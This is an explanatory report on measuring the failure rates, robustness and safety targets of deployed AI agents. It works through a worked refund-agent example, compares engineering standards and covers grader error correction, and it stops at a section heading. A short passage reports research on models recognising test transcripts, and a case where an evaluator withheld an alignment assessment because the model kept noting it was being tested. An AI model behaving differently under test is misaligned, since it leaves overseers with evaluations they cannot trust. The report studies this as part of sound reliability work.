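# Measuring the Reliability and Robustness of Deployed AI Systems over Time

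## What reliability, error and robustness mean for a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system is one that people use for real work, such as a chatbot that answers customers, a program that edits software, or a car that drives itself. Measuring its reliability means estimating how often it fails in that use, and measuring its robustness means finding out how much worse it performs when conditions change. Engineers have long measured both for aircraft and reactors, and many of their methods also apply to AI systems. AI systems are harder to measure in some ways, mainly because the same request can produce different outputs on different days and because often nobody records what the right output would have been.

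Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent, a language model connected to software tools, to handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, applies the shop's refund policy, and then issues the refund, refuses it or passes the case to an employee. It handles 1 million such tasks a month.

| Term | Meaning | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | An event in which the system does not do what its specification requires, under a definition fixed before counting starts | Paying the wrong amount, paying on an ineligible order, or refusing an eligible one |
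| Exposure | The amount of use over which someone counts failures | 1 million tasks |
| Failure rate | Failures divided by exposure | 1,000 failures in 1 million tasks, or 0.1% |
| Reliability | The probability that the system performs its intended function for a stated amount of use under stated operating conditions | 99.9% for a single task |
| Operating conditions | The users, inputs, tools and environments that a reliability claim covers | Requests in English, with the order database and payment system working |
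| Robustness | How little performance falls when inputs, tools or surroundings differ from normal | The failure rate rises only to 0.12% when the database responds slowly |
| Version | One exact configuration of model, prompt, tools, settings and surrounding software | The agent as it ran on 1 March, before the shop reworded its instructions |

The definition of reliability is close to that of an international standard, ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, which defines it as the ability to "perform as required, without failure", over a given time and under given conditions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopts the standard's definition in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). Time is often a poor unit for software, since an agent that sits idle overnight has no chance to fail. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, suggest using miles, task-hours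 or tool calls (single uses of an outside program, such as a database query) instead.

Whatever the unit, reliability falls as use increases. If each task fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. At p = 0.1%, this chance is 99.9% for one task, about 90% for 100 tasks and about 37% for 1,000. A customer with one request is unlikely to see this agent fail, but the shop should expect about 1,000 failures a month.

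An error is a wrong step or intermediate result, and it need not lead to a failure. If the agent misreads a purchase date, rechecks the order and then pays correctly, it has made an error but has not failed. Pan and colleagues want failure definitions to cover unacceptable processes as well as wrong outcomes, so a correct refund paid without the required identity check would count as a failure. They would also count it as a success if a system detects that it lacks grounds for a conclusion and hands the case to a person. A shop that adopts this rule has to limit the share of cases the agent may hand over, because otherwise an agent that handed over every case would score perfectly.

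### The three parts of a reliability claim

Nobody could check the statement that the refund agent is 99.9% reliable on its own. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim has meaning only when it comes with a definition of failure, a specification of the operating conditions (the "operational envelope") and documented evidence.

Changing any one of the three changes what the number means. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 wrong payments in a month and also wrongly refuses 4,000 customers. Its failure rate is 0.1% if only payments count and 0.5% if refusals count too. If the shop restricts the claim to single-item orders, the rate may drop even though the agent hasn't improved. Reviewing 200 tasks without finding a failure is far too little evidence for a 99.9% success rate, because an agent that failed on 1% of tasks would still pass such a review about 13% of the time.

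Pan and colleagues apply this scheme to four companies that tested driverless cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019. The failure is a disengagement, meaning an exit from autonomous mode. The operating conditions are California's public roads, and the evidence is the state-required reports and the miles driven. Waymo had the most disengagements, 224, but the lowest rate, 0.083 per 1,000 miles. Zoox had only 58 but the highest rate, 0.593 per 1,000 miles. Ranking the two companies by count alone would therefore put them in the wrong order. Even the rates are a narrow measure, because a disengagement is not a crash, and dangerous driving is not counted if nobody takes over.

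A change to the prompt, policy, model or tools can also invalidate earlier test results, and Pan and colleagues recommend that the operator document each change and retest whatever it affects. This is why a version is defined as the whole configuration. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) supports this definition with an experiment that varied five parts of a coding agent's setup on four scientific tasks: the information it received, its use of reasoning, its instructions to check itself, its time limit and the size of its model. The information had the largest effect, larger than that of model size, even though the largest model had about eleven times as many parameters as the smallest.

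### Why average accuracy is a different quantity

Developers usually publish a system's average accuracy, the share of test tasks it gets right. This measures capability, but two systems with the same accuracy can differ greatly in reliability.

Suppose two refund agents each succeed on 90% of tasks. Agent A always fails on the same 10%, say orders that customers paid for with two cards, and always succeeds on the rest. Agent B has a 10% chance of failing on any task. The shop can send two-card orders to its employees and leave the rest to A, but it can't divide the work this way with B, because B is equally likely to fail on every task.

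Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* by running each task several times. Their outcome consistency score is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs on a task that succeed. Agent A scores 1, and Agent B, with p = 0.9 on every task, scores 0.64.

The study tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). τ-bench simulates a customer-service desk where agents issue refunds and change bookings, and GAIA consists of general research tasks on the web and in files. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability (how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results). Over 24 months of releases, that score improved only a little, moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster.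 Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation on τ-bench. Because the study used only two benchmarks, and only 26 of the τ-bench tasks were free of known mistakes, it is better evidence that accuracy can improve without a similar gain in reliability than it is of the size of the gap in today's models.

How much unreliability a user can tolerate depends on whether someone checks the system's work. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may still be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its output. The same agent would be unacceptable if it issued refunds on its own.

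### A service can run normally and give worse answers

Ordinary software monitoring tracks whether a service responds, how quickly, and how many requests end in an error message. All of these measures can look normal while the answers get worse.

In March and April 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of them to the model. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering. From 26 March, once a session had been idle for more than an hour, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn, so the agent had less and less record of why it had chosen its steps. On 16 April the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, to limit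 the length of replies; a broader set of tests later showed that this caused a 3% drop in scores. At first, neither the company's tests nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems.

From 5 August 2025, a routing fault sent 0.8% of requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, and a routine change to traffic balancing raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Customers still got replies, but some were degraded. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company's evaluations missed the decline partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes, so errors became more frequent without causing many test failures.

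### Why tests before release are not enough

Tests before release catch many faults before anyone gets hurt, but a single round can give the wrong score even for the tasks it contains. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 programming tasks, for 60,000 runs in all. With nothing changed between runs, an agent's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation persisted when they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% all five times.

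Other tests also show results varying between runs. Wiedmann and colleagues found that in 42% of their configurations a rerun could change whether the agent finished at all, and they needed about five runs to compare configurations reliably. In *AgentLens* (2026), a mid-range model attempted 32 scenarios five times each and had mixed results on 16. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another on an expense-reimbursement task similar to the refund agent's work.

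Some systems are less erratic. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 tasks on a desktop computer five times each. It fully solved 42 tasks every time, two four times, and six never, so those six account for 30 of its 32 failures. Repeated failures like these are much easier to find, provided the test includes the tasks that cause them.

Benchmark tasks tend to be described more carefully and fully than real users' requests. A refund agent tested on "Order 4417 arrived damaged, please refund the full price" will also receive messages like "it came broken??". When *RealSWE* (2026) gave coding agents requests as sparse as those of real users, all seven models solved fewer tasks. One model moved from fourth place to second, so a buyer who relied on the original scores could have chosen the wrong model and expected too much of it.

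The system's surroundings also change after release. Rabanser and colleagues mention migrated databases, new data formats and updated tool libraries. The shop might also shorten its refund period from 30 days to 14. An agent that kept applying the old rule would begin to fail on requests it used to handle correctly, even though the agent itself had not changed. Statisticians call this change drift, and detecting it requires separate methods.

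Some models can also tell when they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. Li and colleagues did not measure whether models act on this ability. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment, a judgement of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Awareness of a test probably has little effect on plain slips, such as a misread date, but staged tests deserve more doubt when they measure whether a model will choose to break a rule.

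### How far the field has got

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has surveyed the practice of measuring AI systems after release. It held three workshops in 2025, which drew about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. The resulting publication, NIST AI 800-4, is by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. They sort monitoring into six categories:

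- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended
- operational: whether it maintains consistent service across its infrastructure
- human factors: whether it is transparent to people and its outputs are of high quality
- security: whether it is secure against attacks and misuse
- compliance: whether it adheres to the relevant laws and directives
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing

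Failure rates, robustness and drift, the matter of the sections that follow, belong mainly to functionality.

Rao and colleagues judge that best practices, validated methods and common terminology are still at an early stage. Sources differ, for example, on whether robustness is part of reliability. ISO/IEC 25059, a quality standard cited in an ISO/IEC draft, treats it as part of reliability, as do Rabanser and colleagues. A 2024 document from the Bureau of Indian Standards treats the two as separate, and adds that assessing reliability does not determine whether an AI output is factually correct. Read literally, that would allow a refund agent to count as reliable if it ran steadily but made wrong payments. A shared statistical method is also some way off, since StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence — Reliability assessment of AI systems* lists the ISO/IEC specification on the subject as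 a working draft.

*AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 makers of AI products. Of these, 63% reported low confidence that model updates improve their products, and about a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria. Participants in the NIST workshops said that, when monitoring functionality, they lacked data with known correct answers, found it costly to track performance over long periods, and struggled to tell when a model had gone stale. According to Rao and colleagues, participants also questioned whether anyone had established performance baselines, and wanted thresholds at which a decline would trigger a review.

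## Setting a failure-rate target from a safety requirement

The refund agent fails on 0.1% of its tasks, or about 1,000 times a month. Whether the shop can accept this depends on how the failures affect customers and how many are caught in time. A safety requirement states in advance how often a failure of a given severity may occur, under which operating conditions, and with what confidence the operator must show that the system meets this limit. An engineer can then derive the system's target failure rate from the harm the operator will tolerate.

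Suppose the shop worries most about severe failures, which it defines as charging a customer's card more than $500 instead of crediting it, or sending one customer's bank details to another. It will tolerate at most one a month that reaches a customer. Employees review the riskiest cases before the agent's decision takes effect, and this review stops 90% of severe failures. A formula connects these numbers:

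harm rate = exposure × failure probability × share escaping safeguards × probability that an escaped failure does harm

The shop counts any severe failure that reaches a customer as harm, so the last factor is 1. The agent handles 1 million tasks a month, 10% of its severe failures escape review, and the limit is one harmful failure a month. Solving 1 = 1,000,000 × p × 0.1 × 1 gives p = 1/100,000, or at most 10 severe failures per million tasks.

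The target changes when any of these factors changes. If the shop's business doubles and the limit stays at one a month, the agent can make only 5 severe failures per million tasks. If business stays the same but half of the escaped failures turn out to be harmless, it can make 20 per million.

### What the shop has to measure

| Factor | What the shop measures or sets | Unit | Value for the refund agent |
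|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | The harm a failure does | Class, with money lost or people hurt | Severe: a wrong charge above $500, or leaked bank details |
| Exposure | Tasks the agent handles | Tasks per month | 1 million |
| Tolerable rate of harm | Severe failures that reach customers, against a limit the shop sets | Events per month | At most 1 |
| Failure probability | Severe failures the agent makes before review | Failures per million tasks | At most 10 |
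| Share that safeguards stop | Severe failures that review catches, out of all the agent makes | Percent | 90% |
| Harm from escaped failures | Escaped failures that hurt a customer | Percent | 100%, by the shop's definition |
| Operating conditions | Tasks within the stated conditions, and the failure rate in each important group | Percent of tasks; failures per million | Requests in English, database and payment system working |
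| Time to detect and recover | Time from first failure to discovery, and from discovery to repair | Hours | 24 and 4 |
| Required confidence | How firmly the data must rule out a worse rate | Percent | 95% |
| Validity of the evidence | Changes since the test | Version and days | Until the version changes, and 90 days at most |

People have to decide what rate of harm is tolerable, and measurement can only check whether the system stays within it. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines tolerable risk as what is acceptable given the current values of society. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, points out that by this definition German roads were safe, because people kept driving even though more than 5,000 people a year were dying on them. British practice also requires a risk to be as low as reasonably practicable,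 a condition that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) build into their safety-argument templates for autonomous systems. Under that rule, a shop that already met its limit would still have to add a cheap check that halved its severe failures.

An average over all operating conditions can hide a much higher risk for one group of users. Suppose all 10 of the agent's severe failures fall among the 50,000 orders a month that customers pay for in a foreign currency. The failure rate for those orders is 200 per million, twenty times the average. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator for makers of large airplanes, says that a failure that arises only in certain phases of flight should meet the limit in those phases, not just when averaged over the whole flight.

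Detection time matters because a fault keeps causing harm until someone notices it. Suppose an agent has passed its tests, but a bad update then raises its severe failures from 10 to 100 per million tasks. At about 33,000 tasks a day, with review still stopping 90% of these failures, about one reaches a customer every three days. If the shop takes nine days to notice the fault and undo it, it should expect three such failures to reach customers. The review step can also fail. If a software fault lets every case skip review for one day in a 30-day month, the average share of failures that escape review rises from 10% to 13%, which raises the expected harm by 30%. In aviation, a failure that nobody notices when it happens is called latent, and the FAA accepts scheduled checks as a way to limit how long it can last.

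The requirement has to include a confidence level because no test can prove with certainty that a learned system meets its target. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend setting a threshold of acceptability as clearly as possible. They warn that this takes expertise in both risk management and machine learning, since someone has to translate statistical confidence into terms of risk. The number of tasks the shop must check to reach 95% confidence depends on the statistics of small failure counts.

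The requirement can also go out of date even if the agent doesn't change. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of more autonomous vehicles sharing the roads, which changes the conditions the original requirement assumed. For the shop, a new payment method could create a kind of severe failure that the shop's definition doesn't cover.

### When the agent and its reviewers fail on the same cases

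The formula is exact if the shop measures the share of the agent's actual severe failures that escape review. It is inaccurate if the 90% comes from somewhere else, such as a trial in which reviewers looked for mistakes that a manager had planted.

Suppose half of the agent's severe failures come from order records that confuse two customers with the same name. Reviewers read the same records, so they stop only 10% of these failures, but 90% of the others. The share of severe failures that reaches customers is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50%. If the agent made ten severe failures a month, five would reach customers. To stay within its limit, the shop would need an agent that made only two a month.

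In general, the probability that the agent fails on a task and review misses the failure equals the product of the two separate probabilities plus their covariance. The covariance is positive when reviewers tend to miss failures on the same tasks where the agent is likely to fail. In this example the product is 1 in a million and the covariance is 4 in a million, so the true risk is 5 in a million, five times what multiplying gives. The covariance can also be negative, if reviewers are especially good at catching failures on the tasks where the agent is likely to fail, and then multiplying overstates the risk.

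How a shop chooses cases for review can create this dependence. If the agent sends only low-confidence cases to reviewers, the reviewers never see the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

Similarly, a second AI system may be an unreliable reviewer because it may fail on the same cases as the first. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together, and they advise against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that the failures are independent. Two automatic checkers that each miss 10% of failures would together miss 1% if their misses were independent, but could miss 10% if they both missed the same ones.

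In aviation, the FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the maker can show that they are independent. It asks for special attention to causes that could disable a system and its safeguard together, such as a faulty sensor that feeds both or a mistake in the written requirements. A badly worded refund policy would similarly mislead both the agent and the employees.

The FAA also does not consider it feasible to quantify flight-crew errors, and it doesn't accept crew action as a substitute for proper system design. The shop can measure its reviewers' errors more easily, because they do the same task thousands of times and a second team can recheck a random sample, including cases that skipped review. Even so, small mistakes in the estimate matter. If review stops 85% of severe failures instead of the estimated 90%, then 15% escape rather than 10%, and the harm rises by half.

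### Targets in established engineering

IEC 61508 covers functions such as the circuit that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. It grades each function by a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, and each level has a range of permitted failure rates. The unit for these rates depends on how often the function is needed, and changes at one demand a year according to Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors. The ranges below follow a chart by PR electronics, another equipment maker. Each range includes its lower end and excludes its upper end.

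| Level | Rare demands: probability of a dangerous failure per demand | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year. A function that faces one demand a year and fails on one demand in ten fails dangerously about once every ten years, or close to 10⁻⁵ times per hour.

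The standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), confirms the bottom row. For a single, relatively complex system, the lowest failure rates anyone may claim are 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour. Secondary sources often get these figures wrong. Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 requirement as a dangerous failure probability below 10⁻⁵, which is ten times too strict and lacks a unit. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, equates SIL 4 with one failure in 100,000 years. That fits only the strict end of the range, since the lenient end allows one failure in about 11,400 years.

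Using the wrong column is a worse mistake. The refund agent's target of 10 severe failures per million tasks is 10⁻⁵ per task, which looks like SIL 4 for rare demands. But the agent handles about 1,370 tasks an hour, so the second column applies, and its target comes to 0.014 severe failures an hour. That is more than a thousand times the upper limit for SIL 1. (A wrongly charged card is also not the kind of harm that IEC 61508 mainly addresses, which is injury to people and damage to the environment.)

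To qualify for a SIL, a system needs more than a low failure rate. ABB, which makes industrial control systems, lists two further conditions. One concerns the system's architecture, such as how many hardware faults it can tolerate, and the other concerns the methods its makers used to design it.

The FAA's guidance for aviation sets stricter limits for more severe failures. A major failure condition, which might cause passengers physical distress or injuries, may have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The limit drops to 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous condition, which might kill a small number of people, and to 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion flight hours, for a catastrophic one, which involves multiple deaths and usually the loss of the airplane.

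The last figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that system failures caused a tenth of them. This gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all catastrophic system failures together. Checking that total was impractical, so the regulators later assumed that an airplane has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour.

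The limit therefore applies to each failure condition separately. Rabanser and colleagues describe it as a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, but an airplane with 100 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, would average one catastrophic failure every 10 million hours. The FAA says that the values are not accident-rate goals, and that a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ doesn't satisfy the rule if experience indicates that the failure can happen. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability.

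The shop can divide its limit in the same way. If it identifies five kinds of severe failure, it can set a limit of 2 per million tasks for each, so that no single kind can use up the whole allowance unnoticed.

### Applying the levels to learned systems

Engineers disagree about whether SILs make sense for a system that learned its behaviour from data. The difficulty starts with IEC 61508's distinction between random and systematic failures. Parts that wear out fail at random, at a rate engineers can measure, while design mistakes cause systematic failures, which recur whenever the same conditions do. The IEC says the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but the standard still lets a maker that has met all its requirements claim the target rate. For ordinary software, then, a SIL rests largely on how engineers built the program.

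That basis is weak for a learned model. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that following the standard's recommended techniques won't adequately eliminate failures, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. A team could document every stage of the refund agent's development and still not know how the agent treats two customers with the same name.

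*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* notes that AI models typically aim for accuracy of 80 to 99%, far short of the SIL hazard rates, and says railways do not currently use AI in such functions because they need high integrity levels. The two figures are in different units (mistakes per decision and dangerous failures per hour), and most mistakes are not dangerous. Still, a model that made one decision a second with 99% accuracy would make 36 mistakes an hour, and fewer than one in three billion of them could be dangerous for the model to meet SIL 4.

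*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) finds that its statistical methods largely apply whatever the technology, provided engineers take extra care over problems such as overfitting, where a model does well on familiar data and worse on new data. This is sound for counting failures, because the number of dangerous failures per hour is the same quantity whether a valve or a neural network causes them. Collecting enough evidence is harder, and Bloomfield and colleagues note that it may be difficult to turn a model's results on a trial data set into a probability of failure in use.

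Another proposal makes the safety claim for something simpler than the model. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor that detects when an AI component fails and puts the system into a safe state. The paper argues that engineers can verify the monitor under ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, even though they can't verify the component. This approach requires a safe state, and the monitor must detect the failures the component actually makes, so the dependence problem applies here too. The refund agent has a safe state, because the shop can hold a payment and pass the case to an employee. A few lines of ordinary code could also block any charge to a customer's card, regardless of the agent's reasoning, and an engineer could verify that code by established methods.

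A numerical failure-rate target can apply to a learned system, but a record of careful development is poor evidence that the system meets it. The evidence has to come from measurement and from safeguards simple enough to verify.

Standards bodies are still writing the functional safety requirements for AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report that describes methods for three uses: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. A planned series of specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, would add requirements, and the comment period on the ISO/IEC draft of its third part closed in April 2026. IEC 61508 is also due for a third edition. The draft that BSI, the British standards body, published for comment sorts AI software into technology classes.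 The new edition would cover class I without further requirements, but class II only in combination with the extra requirements of TS 22440. The IEC closed voting on part 7 of the new edition on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, recommends deriving an AI system's safety requirements from several inputs, including weaknesses that appear in operation, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). But *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* criticises the specification for assuming that someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. Nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves in limited conditions and can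 hand control back to a driver. The refund agent's formula does it for a much simpler system.

### Why severe failures need limits of their own

Expected harm, the probability of a failure multiplied by its average severity, may not be an adequate replacement for all these limits. Pan and colleagues offer it as a simple measure of risk, but they caution that severity in AI agents is often heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic.

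Suppose the shop compares two agents. Agent C fails 1,000 times a month at $20 per failure, so its expected monthly loss is $20,000. Agent D has only 600 such failures, which cost $12,000, but each month it also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying out every open order by mistake, which would cost $8 million. That risk adds $8,000 to D's expected monthly loss, bringing it to $20,000 as well. A shop with $2 million in reserve could run C indefinitely, but D has about a 1.2% chance of bankrupting it within a year. The shop probably wouldn't see this risk in its first year of records, because there is an almost 99% chance that the mistaken payout doesn't happen that year, in which case D's recorded losses would be about 40% lower than C's.

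Scores on a fixed scale have the same weakness. Rabanser and colleagues weight violations of an agent's rules at 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the average weight and the share of tasks with a violation. An agent with a low-severity violation on 4% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one with a high-severity violation, such as deleting a database, on 1%. The researchers therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint.

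Ladkin finds a related fault in IEC 61508, which defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and "the severity of that harm". A regular cyclist is certain to get scratched sooner or later and has a small chance of being killed. Combining the certainty of harm with the severity of a scratch makes cycling look about as risky as using a screwdriver, while combining it with the severity of death makes it look as risky as jumping off a building.

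Setting a separate limit for each severity class avoids both problems. Per million tasks, the shop might allow 1,000 minor failures, such as a refund a few dollars short, and 10 severe ones. It could also follow the aviation rule and require that no single failure can cause a mass payout. A fixed daily cap on total refunds, enforced by the payment system outside the agent's control, would limit the loss even if the agent tried to pay every customer at once.

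## Finding failures when the correct answer is not recorded

To count failures, someone has to know which tasks failed. When the refund agent pays a customer $40, the log shows the payment but may not show that the correct amount was $14. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that correct answers for deployed systems often arrive late, cost a lot to obtain, or never become available. The shop therefore has to combine several sources of evidence, each of which misses some failures.

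| Source | Example for the refund agent | Typical delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later outcomes | A customer's bank reverses a wrong charge | Weeks or months | Failures nobody disputes, such as an eligible customer who accepts a refusal |
| User reports | A customer complains that a refund is too small | Hours to weeks | Most overpayments, and errors too small to notice |
| Human overrides | An employee changes the agent's decision during review | Minutes to hours | Cases that skip review, and mistakes the reviewer shares |
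| Random audits | An employee rechecks 3,000 tasks chosen at random | Days, or until the next audit | Most rare failures |
| Automated graders | A second model checks every task | Minutes | Failures the grader can't recognise |

User reports are easy to collect, but they are a biased sample. Customers are more likely to complain about a refund that is too small than about one that is too large. A participant in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore automated requests for feedback unless they were unhappy. Some users don't report a problem because it takes too much effort or because they don't know they can. Some failures are too small for any one person to notice. If the agent paid every refund three cents short, the shop might not receive any complaints.

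*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, that estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given rule. The system draws a random sample every day and has a language model label it, so it doesn't depend on user reports. The estimated rates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so a drop in complaints is poor evidence that the refund agent has improved.

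An override is more informative than a complaint because it records both what the system proposed and what a person did instead. But an override doesn't always mean the system failed. An employee might reverse a correct refusal in order to keep a loyal customer, so the shop should have reviewers record a reason. Pan and colleagues treat unnecessary overrides as the equivalent of false alarms in classical reliability work.

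Random audits are the only source in the table that can give an unbiased estimate for every kind of failure, because the choice of tasks doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. They work well for common failures. If the agent fails on 0.1% of tasks, an audit of 3,000 tasks should find about three failures. But if it fails severely on 10 tasks per million, the same audit has only a 3% chance of including at least one of those failures.

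### What a log must hold

A bank dispute that reaches the shop in June may concern a payment from March, when the agent ran on a different model and under a different refund policy. The shop can count that failure properly only if it recorded which model and refund policy were in use at the time.

| Item | What the shop records | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The model, prompt, tools and settings that handled the task | Failures of the old and new agents end up in one count |
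| Exposure | Every task, including those that went well | The shop has a count but no rate |
| Conditions | The customer's message, the payment method, and the order record as the agent read it | Nobody can recheck the decision or find the groups with the highest rates |
| Severity | The class of the failure and the money lost | A refund two dollars short counts the same as a leaked bank account |
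| Corrective action | What the shop changed, and when | Nobody can tell whether the repair worked |

The log has to hold a copy of the order record as the agent saw it, because the record can change later. If an employee corrects a purchase date in April, an auditor who opens the record in June will see the corrected date and may think the agent misread it.

For agents, Pan and colleagues also want a record of the tools used, the permissions checked, any human intervention and whether the system recovered. These records feed a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS), in which staff report each failure, trace its cause, fix it and compare the failure rate before and after the fix. When Pan and colleagues have only descriptions of incidents, with no data on exposure (how much the system was used), they classify causes but don't calculate rates.

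Keeping such a log can be difficult. Rao and colleagues report that records are often scattered across many servers and may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. Pan and colleagues accept that operators may protect sensitive content, as long as enough remains to reconstruct the event.

With a good log, the shop can also count types of failure that it defined only after the messages were sent. Pinterest keeps each day's sample with the versions of the policy, prompt and labelling model, and periodically relabels old samples so that rates stay comparable when a policy changes. If the refund shop decided in June that a rude refusal was a failure, it could still count the rude refusals in its March messages.

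### Why most of a grader's flags can be false

An automated grader can check all million tasks, which no team of employees could do. Suppose the shop uses one to look for severe failures, and the agent fails severely on 10 of the million tasks. The grader's sensitivity, the share of real failures it flags, is 95%. Its specificity, the share of correct outputs it leaves unflagged, is 99.9%.

| | Real failures | Correct outputs | Total |
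|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | about 1,000 | about 1,010 |
| Unflagged | 0.5 | about 998,990 | about 998,990 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

The grader wrongly flags only one in 1,000 correct outputs, but there are about 100,000 correct outputs for every severe failure, so fewer than 1% of its flags mark real failures. A company that reported the number of flags as the number of failures would overstate its severe failures about a hundredfold.

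The same problem occurs, less severely, at higher failure rates. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of items break a rule and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false. They therefore tune the grader's prompt mainly to reduce false flags, while keeping sensitivity above a minimum. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) used an automated scan to look for risky combinations of add-on skills for AI agents, and people upheld an estimated 18% of the scan's flags.

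If the shop knows the grader's error rates, it can correct for them. The apparent rate is the sum of real failures that the grader catches and correct outputs that it wrongly flags:

apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which dates from 1978 and comes from medical screening:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

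For the refund agent, the apparent rate is 0.00100949. The formula gives (0.00100949 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.00001, or 10 per million, which is correct.

The numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in the specificity makes the estimate badly wrong. If the shop believes the specificity is 99.91% when it is really 99.90%, the formula gives 115 failures per million. If it believes 99.89%, the formula gives −95, which is impossible. An error of 0.01 percentage points shifts the estimate by about 100 per million, ten times the true rate. Measuring the specificity to within 0.01 points with 95% confidence would require people to check about 384,000 correct outputs.

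The formula is more useful for common failures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a confidence interval for it that accounts for uncertainty in both the graded tasks and the grader's error rates. The paper also derives a condition for when it is better to use human labels to measure a grader than to review random tasks directly. Under that condition, a grader that is right 95% of the time on both failures and correct outputs is worth using only if the true failure rate is between about 6% and 94%. For the refund agent's severe failures, the corrected estimate would have about 110 times the variance of an estimate from random review with the same number of human labels.

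Lee and colleagues also tested seven model graders on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' replies. None was accurate enough to beat human review alone. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so.

### Checking flags and sampling the rest

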